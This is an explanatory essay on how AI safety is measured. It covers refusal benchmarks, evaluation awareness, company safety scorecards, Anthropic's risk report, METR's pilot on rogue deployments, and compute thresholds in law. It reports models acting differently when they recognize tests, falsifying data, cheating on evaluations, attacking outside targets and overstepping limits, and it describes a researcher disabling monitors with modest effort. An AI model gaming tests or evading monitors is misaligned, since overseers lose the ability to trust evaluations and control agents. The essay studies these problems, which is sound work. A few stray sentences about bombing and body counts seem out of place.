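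The model from the start, which refused 990 of 1,000 harmful requests, might always answer the same ten and never answer the rest. Anyone who finds one of those ten can then reliably get help with it. Or the model might have a 1 percent chance of answering any request on any try, in which case someone who makes the same request 100 times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, chance of getting an answer. The company would report 99 percent in both cases, but it would need to fix ten specific gaps in the first and limit repeated attempts in the second.

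### Whether the scores influence decisions

*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, November 2026) reports interviews with five people who had built safety benchmarks, four of them in industry. The interviewees hoped that others would use benchmarks to guide progress, compare models and hold developers to account, but they often did not know whether anyone was using theirs. Only one updated a benchmark regularly, and the field has no agreed rules for retiring old ones.

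The participants from industry said that safety evaluations informed important decisions at their companies. For these evaluations, they relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) rather than published benchmarks. One participant thought published benchmarks mostly let a company say "oh, my product is okay".

Five people recruited through professional contacts and social media can't represent the industry, and they may overstate how good their employers' methods are. If they are right, though, there is less reason to fear that benchmark scores have displaced safety as the goal inside companies. Outsiders would also be seeing the weaker evidence, since companies rarely publish their internal evaluations.

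Akhtar and colleagues found scores on 190 benchmarks in 61 model cards and technical reports that major developers released between 2022 and 2025. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias in recent commercial releases, although it seems to track reasoning better than bias. Ren and colleagues had already criticized Google DeepMind for presenting accuracy on one part of BBQ as a safety result when the benchmark's creators had included that part as a control. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found no broad safety protocol that developers apply consistently, so it is hard to compare one company's figures with another's.

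None of this shows that a company released a model because of its refusal or bias score, which may only have been included to make the announcement look better. These scores are clearly indicators, but there is little evidence that companies treat them as targets. Tests of dangerous capabilities are different, because some companies have made commitments that depend on the results. Refusal and bias scores may have more influence on customers, journalists and funders than on release decisions. These groups have little other information to judge by, and safetywashing would mislead them.

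### The case for an imperfect benchmark

Many researchers would say they never meant a benchmark to certify anything. An engineer who changes a model's safety training can run the same prompts before and after, with the same judge. Most of the problems above then shrink, because the model's general capability has barely changed and a harsh judge lowers both versions' scores. Koyejo compares this use of a benchmark to a compass. The stable extremes that Khan and Hadfield-Menell found also support it, since almost any of their benchmarks would have caught a model that had lost its ability to refuse.

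Ren and colleagues agree that comparing versions of a single model is sound, but they doubt that the practice will last. In earlier research on image recognition, scientists proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later work returned to measures that didn't. Once a benchmark is popular, people want to quote it for every new model. They therefore recommend benchmarks that can't easily rise with capability, such as calibration error instead of the Brier score.

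Even an engineer who uses a benchmark only to check whether a model is improving can be misled. New safety training may teach a model to refuse and then explain at length why the request is dangerous. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that some judges count such explanations as unsafe while others don't, so the score could fall even though the model had improved. The refusal score could also rise because the model had started turning away nurses who ask about overdoses. Testing the model on harmless questions as well as harmful ones would reveal this.

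## Tests that a model can recognize

Even a benchmark with good prompts and a fair judge relies on the model responding to a test as it would to a real user. A model that can tell the difference might behave better during a test than in real use. It might also behave worse because nothing real seems to be at stake, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. The enemy could similarly influence the body count, because it often chose when to fight.

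Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Discussions of it often confuse three claims: that models can recognize tests, that they mention this in their written reasoning, and that recognizing a test changes their behavior. A test misleads only if behavior changes, which is also the hardest of the three to measure.

### Whether models can tell

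One way to test whether a model can recognize a test is to show it the transcript of a finished conversation and ask whether it came from one. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts and nine models. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues revised the method and tried it on 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five either-or questions about each transcript. If four of five answers pointed to a test, the transcript scored 0.8.

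EvalDetectBench summarized the results as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Needham and colleagues had earlier found values up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents. The 12 models in EvalDetectBench scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each company did best, with 0.89 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 0.87 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.83 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

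Some of this may be recognition of writing style. In a side experiment with real conversations, every model rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores. The real transcripts came from public sources, which may not resemble a company's private traffic. The method also depends on models answering honestly, which nobody has checked.

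Researchers can avoid asking the model anything if they have access to its internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models this way. They took 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. One prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and Heidari and colleagues averaged the difference in internal activity:

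v = (1/16) × Σ (activity for "real user" − activity for "AI evaluator")

They then measured how far each new prompt pointed along v. This measure separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Choosing the best layer inflates the result, and the two sets of prompts differ in other ways besides whether they are tests. But a random direction did not separate them as well. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) found that the internal signal grew with model size across 15 models, the largest about 260 times the size of the smallest.

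### Whether they say so

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when no one asks. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators search that reasoning for remarks about being in a test.

Such remarks have become common in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) traces them through the training of the company's o3 model. The share of alignment tests in which o3 made such remarks rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during a stage that rewarded it for solving difficult tasks but included no alignment training.

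Newer models show higher rates of evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, an independent testing group, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model mentioned being tested in 41.1 percent of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and in 50.6 percent at Astra's maximum setting. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models have gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly American levels within a few months.

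A model may recognize a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues gave each of their six models 1,000 questions from the honesty benchmark, three times each. At least 93.9 percent of every model's answers contained no sign of test awareness. The internal signal barely predicted which answers contained such signs, with a correlation below 0.19, and in most of the models a random direction predicted them at least as well.

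Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used models that researchers had trained to add type hints (optional labels in computer code) more often during tests. When they removed every detectable mention of testing from the models' reasoning, the models still added type hints more often in tests than in real use, by 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in another. This shows that the behavior can continue when the reasoning doesn't mention testing, but it doesn't show how often that happens in models without this special training.

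Later training can also make the remarks nearly disappear. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify a log, the share of samples with reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9 percent at the end of the training stage Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied to 2.7 percent at the model's release. Misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent over the same period. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may still have been reacting to oversight without mentioning it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which.

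### Whether it changes what they do

A model's ability to recognize tests is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves. Anthropic has tried to measure awareness and its influence together, using a judge model to assess from evidence about a model's internal activity whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

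The simplest experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another pseudonymous researcher, peralice (2026), used a task with a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the sentence and 7 percent with it. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 percent without it and 53 percent with it. The work covers only one task, and peralice calls it tentative. The sentence may also have acted as a warning, which is different from the model suspecting a test on its own.

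Other researchers change the internal signal instead. They add a multiple of a direction such as v to the model's activity while it writes, a technique called steering:

new activity = old activity + α × v

A positive α pushes the model towards its "real user" state, and a negative α pushes it towards its "AI evaluator" state. If behavior changes while the prompt stays the same, a plausible cause is a change in the model's belief about whether it is being tested.

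In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes how Anthropic suppressed features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this effect occurred only in some cases. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) point to the opposite danger in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when they think there will be no real consequences.

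Steering can also mislead researchers. A direction associated with fakeness may also carry general caution, so suppressing it could make a model reckless for reasons unrelated to tests. Strong steering can also break a model, and one that Heidari and colleagues studied began to return empty answers. The method is easiest to check when researchers know the right answer in advance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, and steering then made it behave during the test as it did with real users.

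The same paper cites a contrary finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on their behavior. Results may be mixed because the effect depends on the kind of test the model describes. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, one open model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of instruction-following than when it described a test of its limits. Averaging over both kinds of remark could hide a large effect.

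### More realistic tests

Evaluators can also try to make tests harder to recognize. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a simulated workplace that models doing ordinary tasks could not reliably distinguish from real use, but they could still recognize the alignment tests in it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly finds that awareness depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the setting is. Removing obviously artificial details may therefore not be enough, because an unsupervised chance to do something terrible is unusual in real work.

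To test models on real work, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new ending. An AI monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of Sol's. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. But when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags, so stated awareness of testing doesn't explain the improvement.

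The simulation was fairly realistic. A judge model asked to pick the real ending from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, and 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. A bigger worry is that OpenAI judged misconduct from the models' written reasoning, and it reports elsewhere in the document that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misconduct than Sol's did. This could explain some of the fall in flags. The tasks also came from OpenAI's employees, whose requests may differ from its customers'.

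### How much awareness could hide

Let q be the share of test runs in which a model recognizes the test, a its misconduct rate in those runs, and u its rate in the others. The test reports

r = q × a + (1 − q) × u

If awareness only ever improves behavior, the worst case is a model that behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes the test. Then a is 0, and its rate when unaware is

u = r / (1 − q)

When q is 50.6 percent, the highest rate in Apollo's tests of Astra, u is about twice the reported rate, and when q is 95 percent, u is 20 times the reported rate. Unspoken awareness matters so much because it could push q close to 100 percent, where the test reveals almost nothing.

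In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Astra recognized the test in 50.6 percent of these runs, it falsified data in at most 0.34 percent of the remaining 4,940. For Astra to falsify data as often as Sol when it didn't recognize the test, it would have had to recognize the test in about 99.5 percent of runs, and to do so without saying so in about half of all runs. That seems unlikely, but current methods can't rule it out. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, notes that Astra generally verbalizes less than its predecessors. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that low rates of misbehavior in them were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

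Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. UK AISI tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Its reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, these results are much weaker evidence of real danger. But UK AISI points out that other companies' models have mistaken real environments for simulations before overstepping their limits.

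Some evaluators have avoided letting a proxy displace the goal by refusing to rely on results they had reason to doubt. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often recognized them as tests. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a formal alignment assessment of another model for the same reason.

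### When developers train on the test

Developers can also create a gap between test scores and real performance by letting benchmark questions into a model's training data, even by accident. The model can then score well by remembering the answers, whether or not it recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data included questions from several standard benchmarks. Testing a model on new questions of the same kind should expose this problem, but not evaluation awareness, because new questions can look just as much like a test as old ones.

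Contamination and test recognition can be hard to separate. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information online. Some answers had leaked onto the web, which is ordinary contamination. But in other cases the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. OpenAI suggests that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, the result should be treated much like one from a contaminated test.

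### Measurement inside the system it measures

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, trace both problems to developers competing on test results and organizing their work around them, so that the tests help shape the models they are supposed to check. They compare this with Volkswagen and argue that an AI model could learn to do what its cars did, without anyone intending it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. The paper concludes that every measure becomes less reliable under enough pressure, and that regulators should keep checking whether their tests still track the risks they care about.

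The claim that nothing stands between a test and a model's adaptation to it is too strong. Taking a test does not change a model unless someone then trains it on the results or on something similar. But the o3 findings support a weaker version of the argument, because the model's remarks about alignment tests increased during training that included no such tests. Keeping tests out of the training data may therefore not be enough to prevent a model from adapting to them.

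Gasser and colleagues do not think this makes measurement useless. Capability tests have an advantage here, because a model that recognizes a test can hide a skill but can't demonstrate one it lacks. For example, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed a multi-step simulated cyberattack, which sets a lower bound on what the model can do.

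Evaluators still have to check how a model succeeded, because a model that finds the answer key has not shown the skill being tested. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), UK AISI reports finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A lower bound on capability also can't show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, which a company needs to know before releasing it without extra protections. Tests of good behavior don't provide even a lower bound, because a model that refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests has shown that it can refuse them, but not that it will do so for a real user.

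## Scorecards and risk reports on AI companies

Tests can't show for certain how a model will treat real users, so some groups grade the company behind it. They check whether the company tests for dangerous skills, lets outsiders check its work and has a plan for things going wrong. Some companies also assess themselves in risk reports, where they argue for a conclusion such as "the risk is low". Most of the evidence in both the scorecards and the risk reports comes from the company being assessed.

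### Three scorecards

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence came from company documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026, and from the companies' answers to a survey. Seven experts in AI and its governance then gave the companies letter grades in each domain, weighting the indicators within it as they saw fit. Not every expert graded every domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades with equal weight.

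| Company | Overall grade | Score (0 to 4.3) | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
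| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F | No |

All nine companies did better on sharing information than on existential safety, which covers their preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower, because it scores only what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A typical indicator, from *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), is whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labor. For the 2025 edition, seven companies wrote their own reports and the index team compiled the other six (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). The average score fell to 40 out of 100, with IBM first and xAI and Midjourney last,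 according to a summary of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team had made several indicators harder and was scoring some companies for the first time. The two companies that came last were both new to the index. The fall in scores therefore doesn't show that companies became more secretive.

SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, rates the companies' frontier safety frameworks. In July 2025 it used 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A company got 0 percent on a criterion that its framework didn't mention and 100 percent for exemplary implementation. Anthropic came first with 35 percent, followed by OpenAI (33), Meta (22), Google DeepMind (20) and xAI (18), and SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak". It last updated the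 ratings in July 2026. Giving 100 percent for implementation is odd, because a framework describes what a company intends to do and can't show whether anyone has done it.

The scorecards also share indicators and evidence. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to assess safety frameworks, although the institute's own experts did the grading. The institute also took some benchmark results from HELM Safety, the leaderboard whose averages can hide large differences between models. Two scorecards that rank Anthropic first are therefore weaker evidence of its lead than two separate investigations would be.

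### What goes into a safety grade

The table below sorts the 37 indicators of the AI Safety Index by what a grader mainly looks at. In the last column, the indicators within a domain have equal weight, though graders don't have to weight them equally.

| Kind of indicator | Examples | Number | Share of indicators | Share of overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents, statements and signatures | Safety framework, whistleblowing policy, signing the EU code of practice | 19 | 51% | 53% |
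| Internal practices | Testing for dangerous skills, monitoring AI used inside the company | 13 | 35% | 38% |
| Safety outcomes | Benchmark results, record of serious incidents | 5 | 14% | 9% |

Some of these choices are debatable, such as counting published safety research as a document when it is also something a company does. Outcomes would still be the smallest group if a few indicators moved to other groups. The five outcome indicators make up a smaller share of the grade than of the indicators because they are all in a domain with nine indicators, while some domains have only four.

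The outcome group is also weaker than its name suggests. Four of its five indicators are sets of benchmark results. The fifth, which covers the company's record of serious incidents and its response to them, makes up about 2 percent of the overall grade on the same assumption. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the Future of Life Institute agrees that the domain probably understates the harm.

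Graders also learn about internal practices largely from what companies publish or write in the survey. The institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. When a company discloses little, the institute often can't tell whether it is also doing little. So the grades depend on disclosure even more than the 53 percent suggests.

### Raising a grade without reducing risk

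A company could publish its whistleblowing policy, file a report under the G7's voluntary scheme or complete the institute's survey without changing how it builds or tests a model. Completing the survey is itself an indicator.

A small improvement can change a company's grade because each letter has a minimum score. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's 2.28 earned it a C, down from a C+ in the previous edition. If the graders had weighted the ten information-sharing indicators evenly, a rise of 1.2 points on one of them, roughly from a C to a B+, would have added 0.12 to the domain score and 0.02 to the overall score, enough for OpenAI to keep its C+.

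The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh in an edition whose survey it didn't answer. Answering may earn credit, or companies with more to show may be more willing to answer. Reviewers had other complaints about xAI, including that they saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Z.ai answered and Alibaba Cloud didn't, yet their scores differ by only 0.01, so answering isn't worth much by itself. The Transparency Index shows a similar pattern. IBM, at the top, wrote its own report, while the index team had to compile the reports for xAI and Midjourney, at the bottom.

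There seems to be no well-documented case of a company taking such a step only for the grade. That motive would be hard to prove, since a policy published to please graders can be identical to one published out of conviction. But reviewers found a gap between documents and practice at Meta. They thought its written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but objected that Meta was holding someone to an agreement not to criticize the company and was stifling dissent in other ways. The index has a separate indicator for whether employees feel safe reporting problems, and Meta got a D+ for governance.

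Safety frameworks have a similar weakness. Five companies published or expanded theirs as legal deadlines approached. Over a longer period, four of the five also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development near certain danger points, a retreat reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A grader who only checked which topics a framework covered would give credit for the added material and miss the weaker commitments. This panel noticed and criticized the change, though Anthropic still got a B- for its framework, the highest grade in that domain.

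The Future of Life Institute says in its two-page summary that it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies. It therefore intends the grades as targets, with public embarrassment as the penalty for doing badly, and it should expect companies to look for the easiest way to raise them.

### The case for scoring disclosure

Disclosure is easy to score because anyone can check it. Two graders will usually agree on whether a company has published its model's system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model), but they might disagree badly about whether the company has a good safety culture.

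Disclosure also makes other checks possible, because SaferAI can only criticize published frameworks. The survey also reveals new facts. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, which announced the previous edition for the institute, Cumming (2025) credited the five participating companies with giving the public "critical new information".

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Publishing the evidence lets outsiders dispute the method as well as the conclusion. But Partnership on AI (2026) warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*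 that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure.

A company that discloses a lot gives its critics more evidence to use against it. Anthropic revealed in August 2026 that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. A competitor with the same gap could have looked better by not disclosing it. Graders can reduce this problem by giving credit for a disclosure separately from any penalty for what it reveals.

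A transparency score is a fair measure of transparency, and Wan and colleagues call theirs a transparency score. A problem arises when disclosure makes up more than half of a grade that readers take as a measure of safety.

### A right conclusion from weak evidence

Anthropic disclosed the classifier gap in a risk report covering February to July 2026. The report is 186 pages long, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low".

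Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behavior generally and is still unknown to the company. Anthropic bases this claim about misalignment on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behavior, how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. It acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which would weaken the assessment.

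Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

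It isn't contradictory to accept a conclusion and reject most of the argument for it. For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe, it has to try, be able to do it, and get past the safeguards:

risk = P(tries) × P(able, if it tries) × P(gets past safeguards, if it tries and is able)

If the second probability is 0.001, the risk is at most 0.1 percent, even when the model is certain to try and the safeguards are useless. A company could measure alignment and safeguards badly and still be right that the risk is low. If a later model is more capable and the second probability rises to 0.5, the upper limit becomes 50 percent, and the actual risk depends on those two badly measured factors. These numbers are invented, but they show why METR's agreement about the models of July 2026 doesn't automatically apply to their successors.

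In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, citing in part a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

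A weak method adds little even when its answer is right. Suppose a reader starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the risk is high. A good method would report "low" 95 percent of the time when the risk is low, but only 10 percent of the time when it is high. After such a report, the chance that the risk is high is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2 percent

If the method would also report "low" 80 percent of the time when the risk is high, the chance that the risk is high only falls to about 8.6 percent. The report may well be correct, but the reader learns almost nothing from it.

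Readers of the public version may have less information than the evaluators. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version added that an overall speed-up of more than two seemed plausible, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. "Less than two" was accurate for that indicator but less informative than "about two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

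METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason, which is a fair one, was that the information could help other developers move faster. But the redactions prevent outsiders from judging whether a "low" rating has displaced the goal it was meant to track, because they would need to know which decisions Anthropic based on the rating and what contrary evidence it had at the time.

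### METR's pilot inside four companies

Earlier in 2026, METR had taken a different approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning, and shared information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed each company's situation over a month, rather than one model at its release, because an agent can do damage inside a company before any customer has used it.

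The evaluators asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity. On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. They were much worse at strategic judgment and stealth. On motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It drew on real incidents, cheating during its own tests and what it knew about the companies' training methods, and gave little weight to misbehavior benchmarks or staged demonstrations.

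To examine opportunity, one METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. This protection depends on models continuing to reason in readable language.

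METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but couldn't have kept it running against a serious effort to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months. These findings are more useful than a grade for deciding what to fix, because they show what limited the risk and how long that might last.

The companies could redact information about themselves from the public report but had no right to approve it. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected some of its choices. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. As a result, its report doesn't rank the four companies by safety. The Future of Life Institute does rank them, but it relies largely on documents and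 had seen far less than METR.

Any participant could also leave without METR telling the public. The four named companies stayed, but readers would not know if a fifth had joined and then dropped out because it disliked what the evaluators were finding.

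## Thresholds in laws and company safety policies

METR's evaluators could describe a danger in degrees, but people who write laws and company policies have to decide exactly when a duty begins. Developers need to know in advance which rules will apply to them, and regulators can't examine every model. Setting a limit before testing also protects a company from the temptation to put it just above whatever its model scored.

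Any threshold treats some very similar cases differently. In Vietnam, the rounding of hamlet scores made aircraft more likely to bomb one of two nearly identical hamlets than the other. Unlike the villagers, AI developers know where the threshold is and can try to stay on the side that suits them.

### Training operations as a proxy

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models deserve special attention. Compute serves as a proxy for the model's capability, which in turn serves as a proxy for its danger, but both proxies are imprecise. A developer can waste compute on poor data, and a small model trained only on virology could be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes good essays.

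The danger itself is hard to count in advance. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the California law, catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Operations are much easier to count. A common estimate is

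operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 4.2 trillion tokens of training text, the estimate is

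6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.01 × 10²⁵

This is just over the European threshold. Trained on 4.1 trillion tokens, the same model would need 9.8 × 10²⁴ operations and fall just under it, though no user would notice the difference. It would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶.

| Law | Training operations | Annual revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | No test | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
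| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Any | Publish a transparency report on the model |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million | Also publish a safety framework and assessments of catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report safety incidents |

The Commission's guidelines, as reprinted by PPC Land (2025), define systemic risks as risks that are specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and can significantly affect the EU market. In California, the basic transparency report covers matters such as a model's release date, intended uses and restrictions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York also has two tiers, and the law firm Davis Polk says the heaviest duties fall on the large developers.

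The revenue test picks out companies that can afford the paperwork, and accountants can check it, but it is not really a proxy for danger. JD Supra describes New York's original law as covering developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test. A lab that had raised billions of dollars to train models but sold very little would have met the old definition of a large developer but would not meet the new one.

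The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the new maximum is 0.2 percent of revenue. Matching California's rules simplifies compliance for developers, but a company could rationally treat a penalty that small as a business expense.

### What the count leaves out

Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of a larger model's output takes about 9.6 × 10²² operations, or 1 percent of the European threshold, yet the small model may pick up much of what the larger one can do.

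The Commission has partly dealt with distillation. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), developers must count the computing used for the original model when they work out whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. But a developer who copies a competitor's model by collecting its answers may not know how much computing the original took. New York's original law explicitly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, while California's law doesn't mention them.

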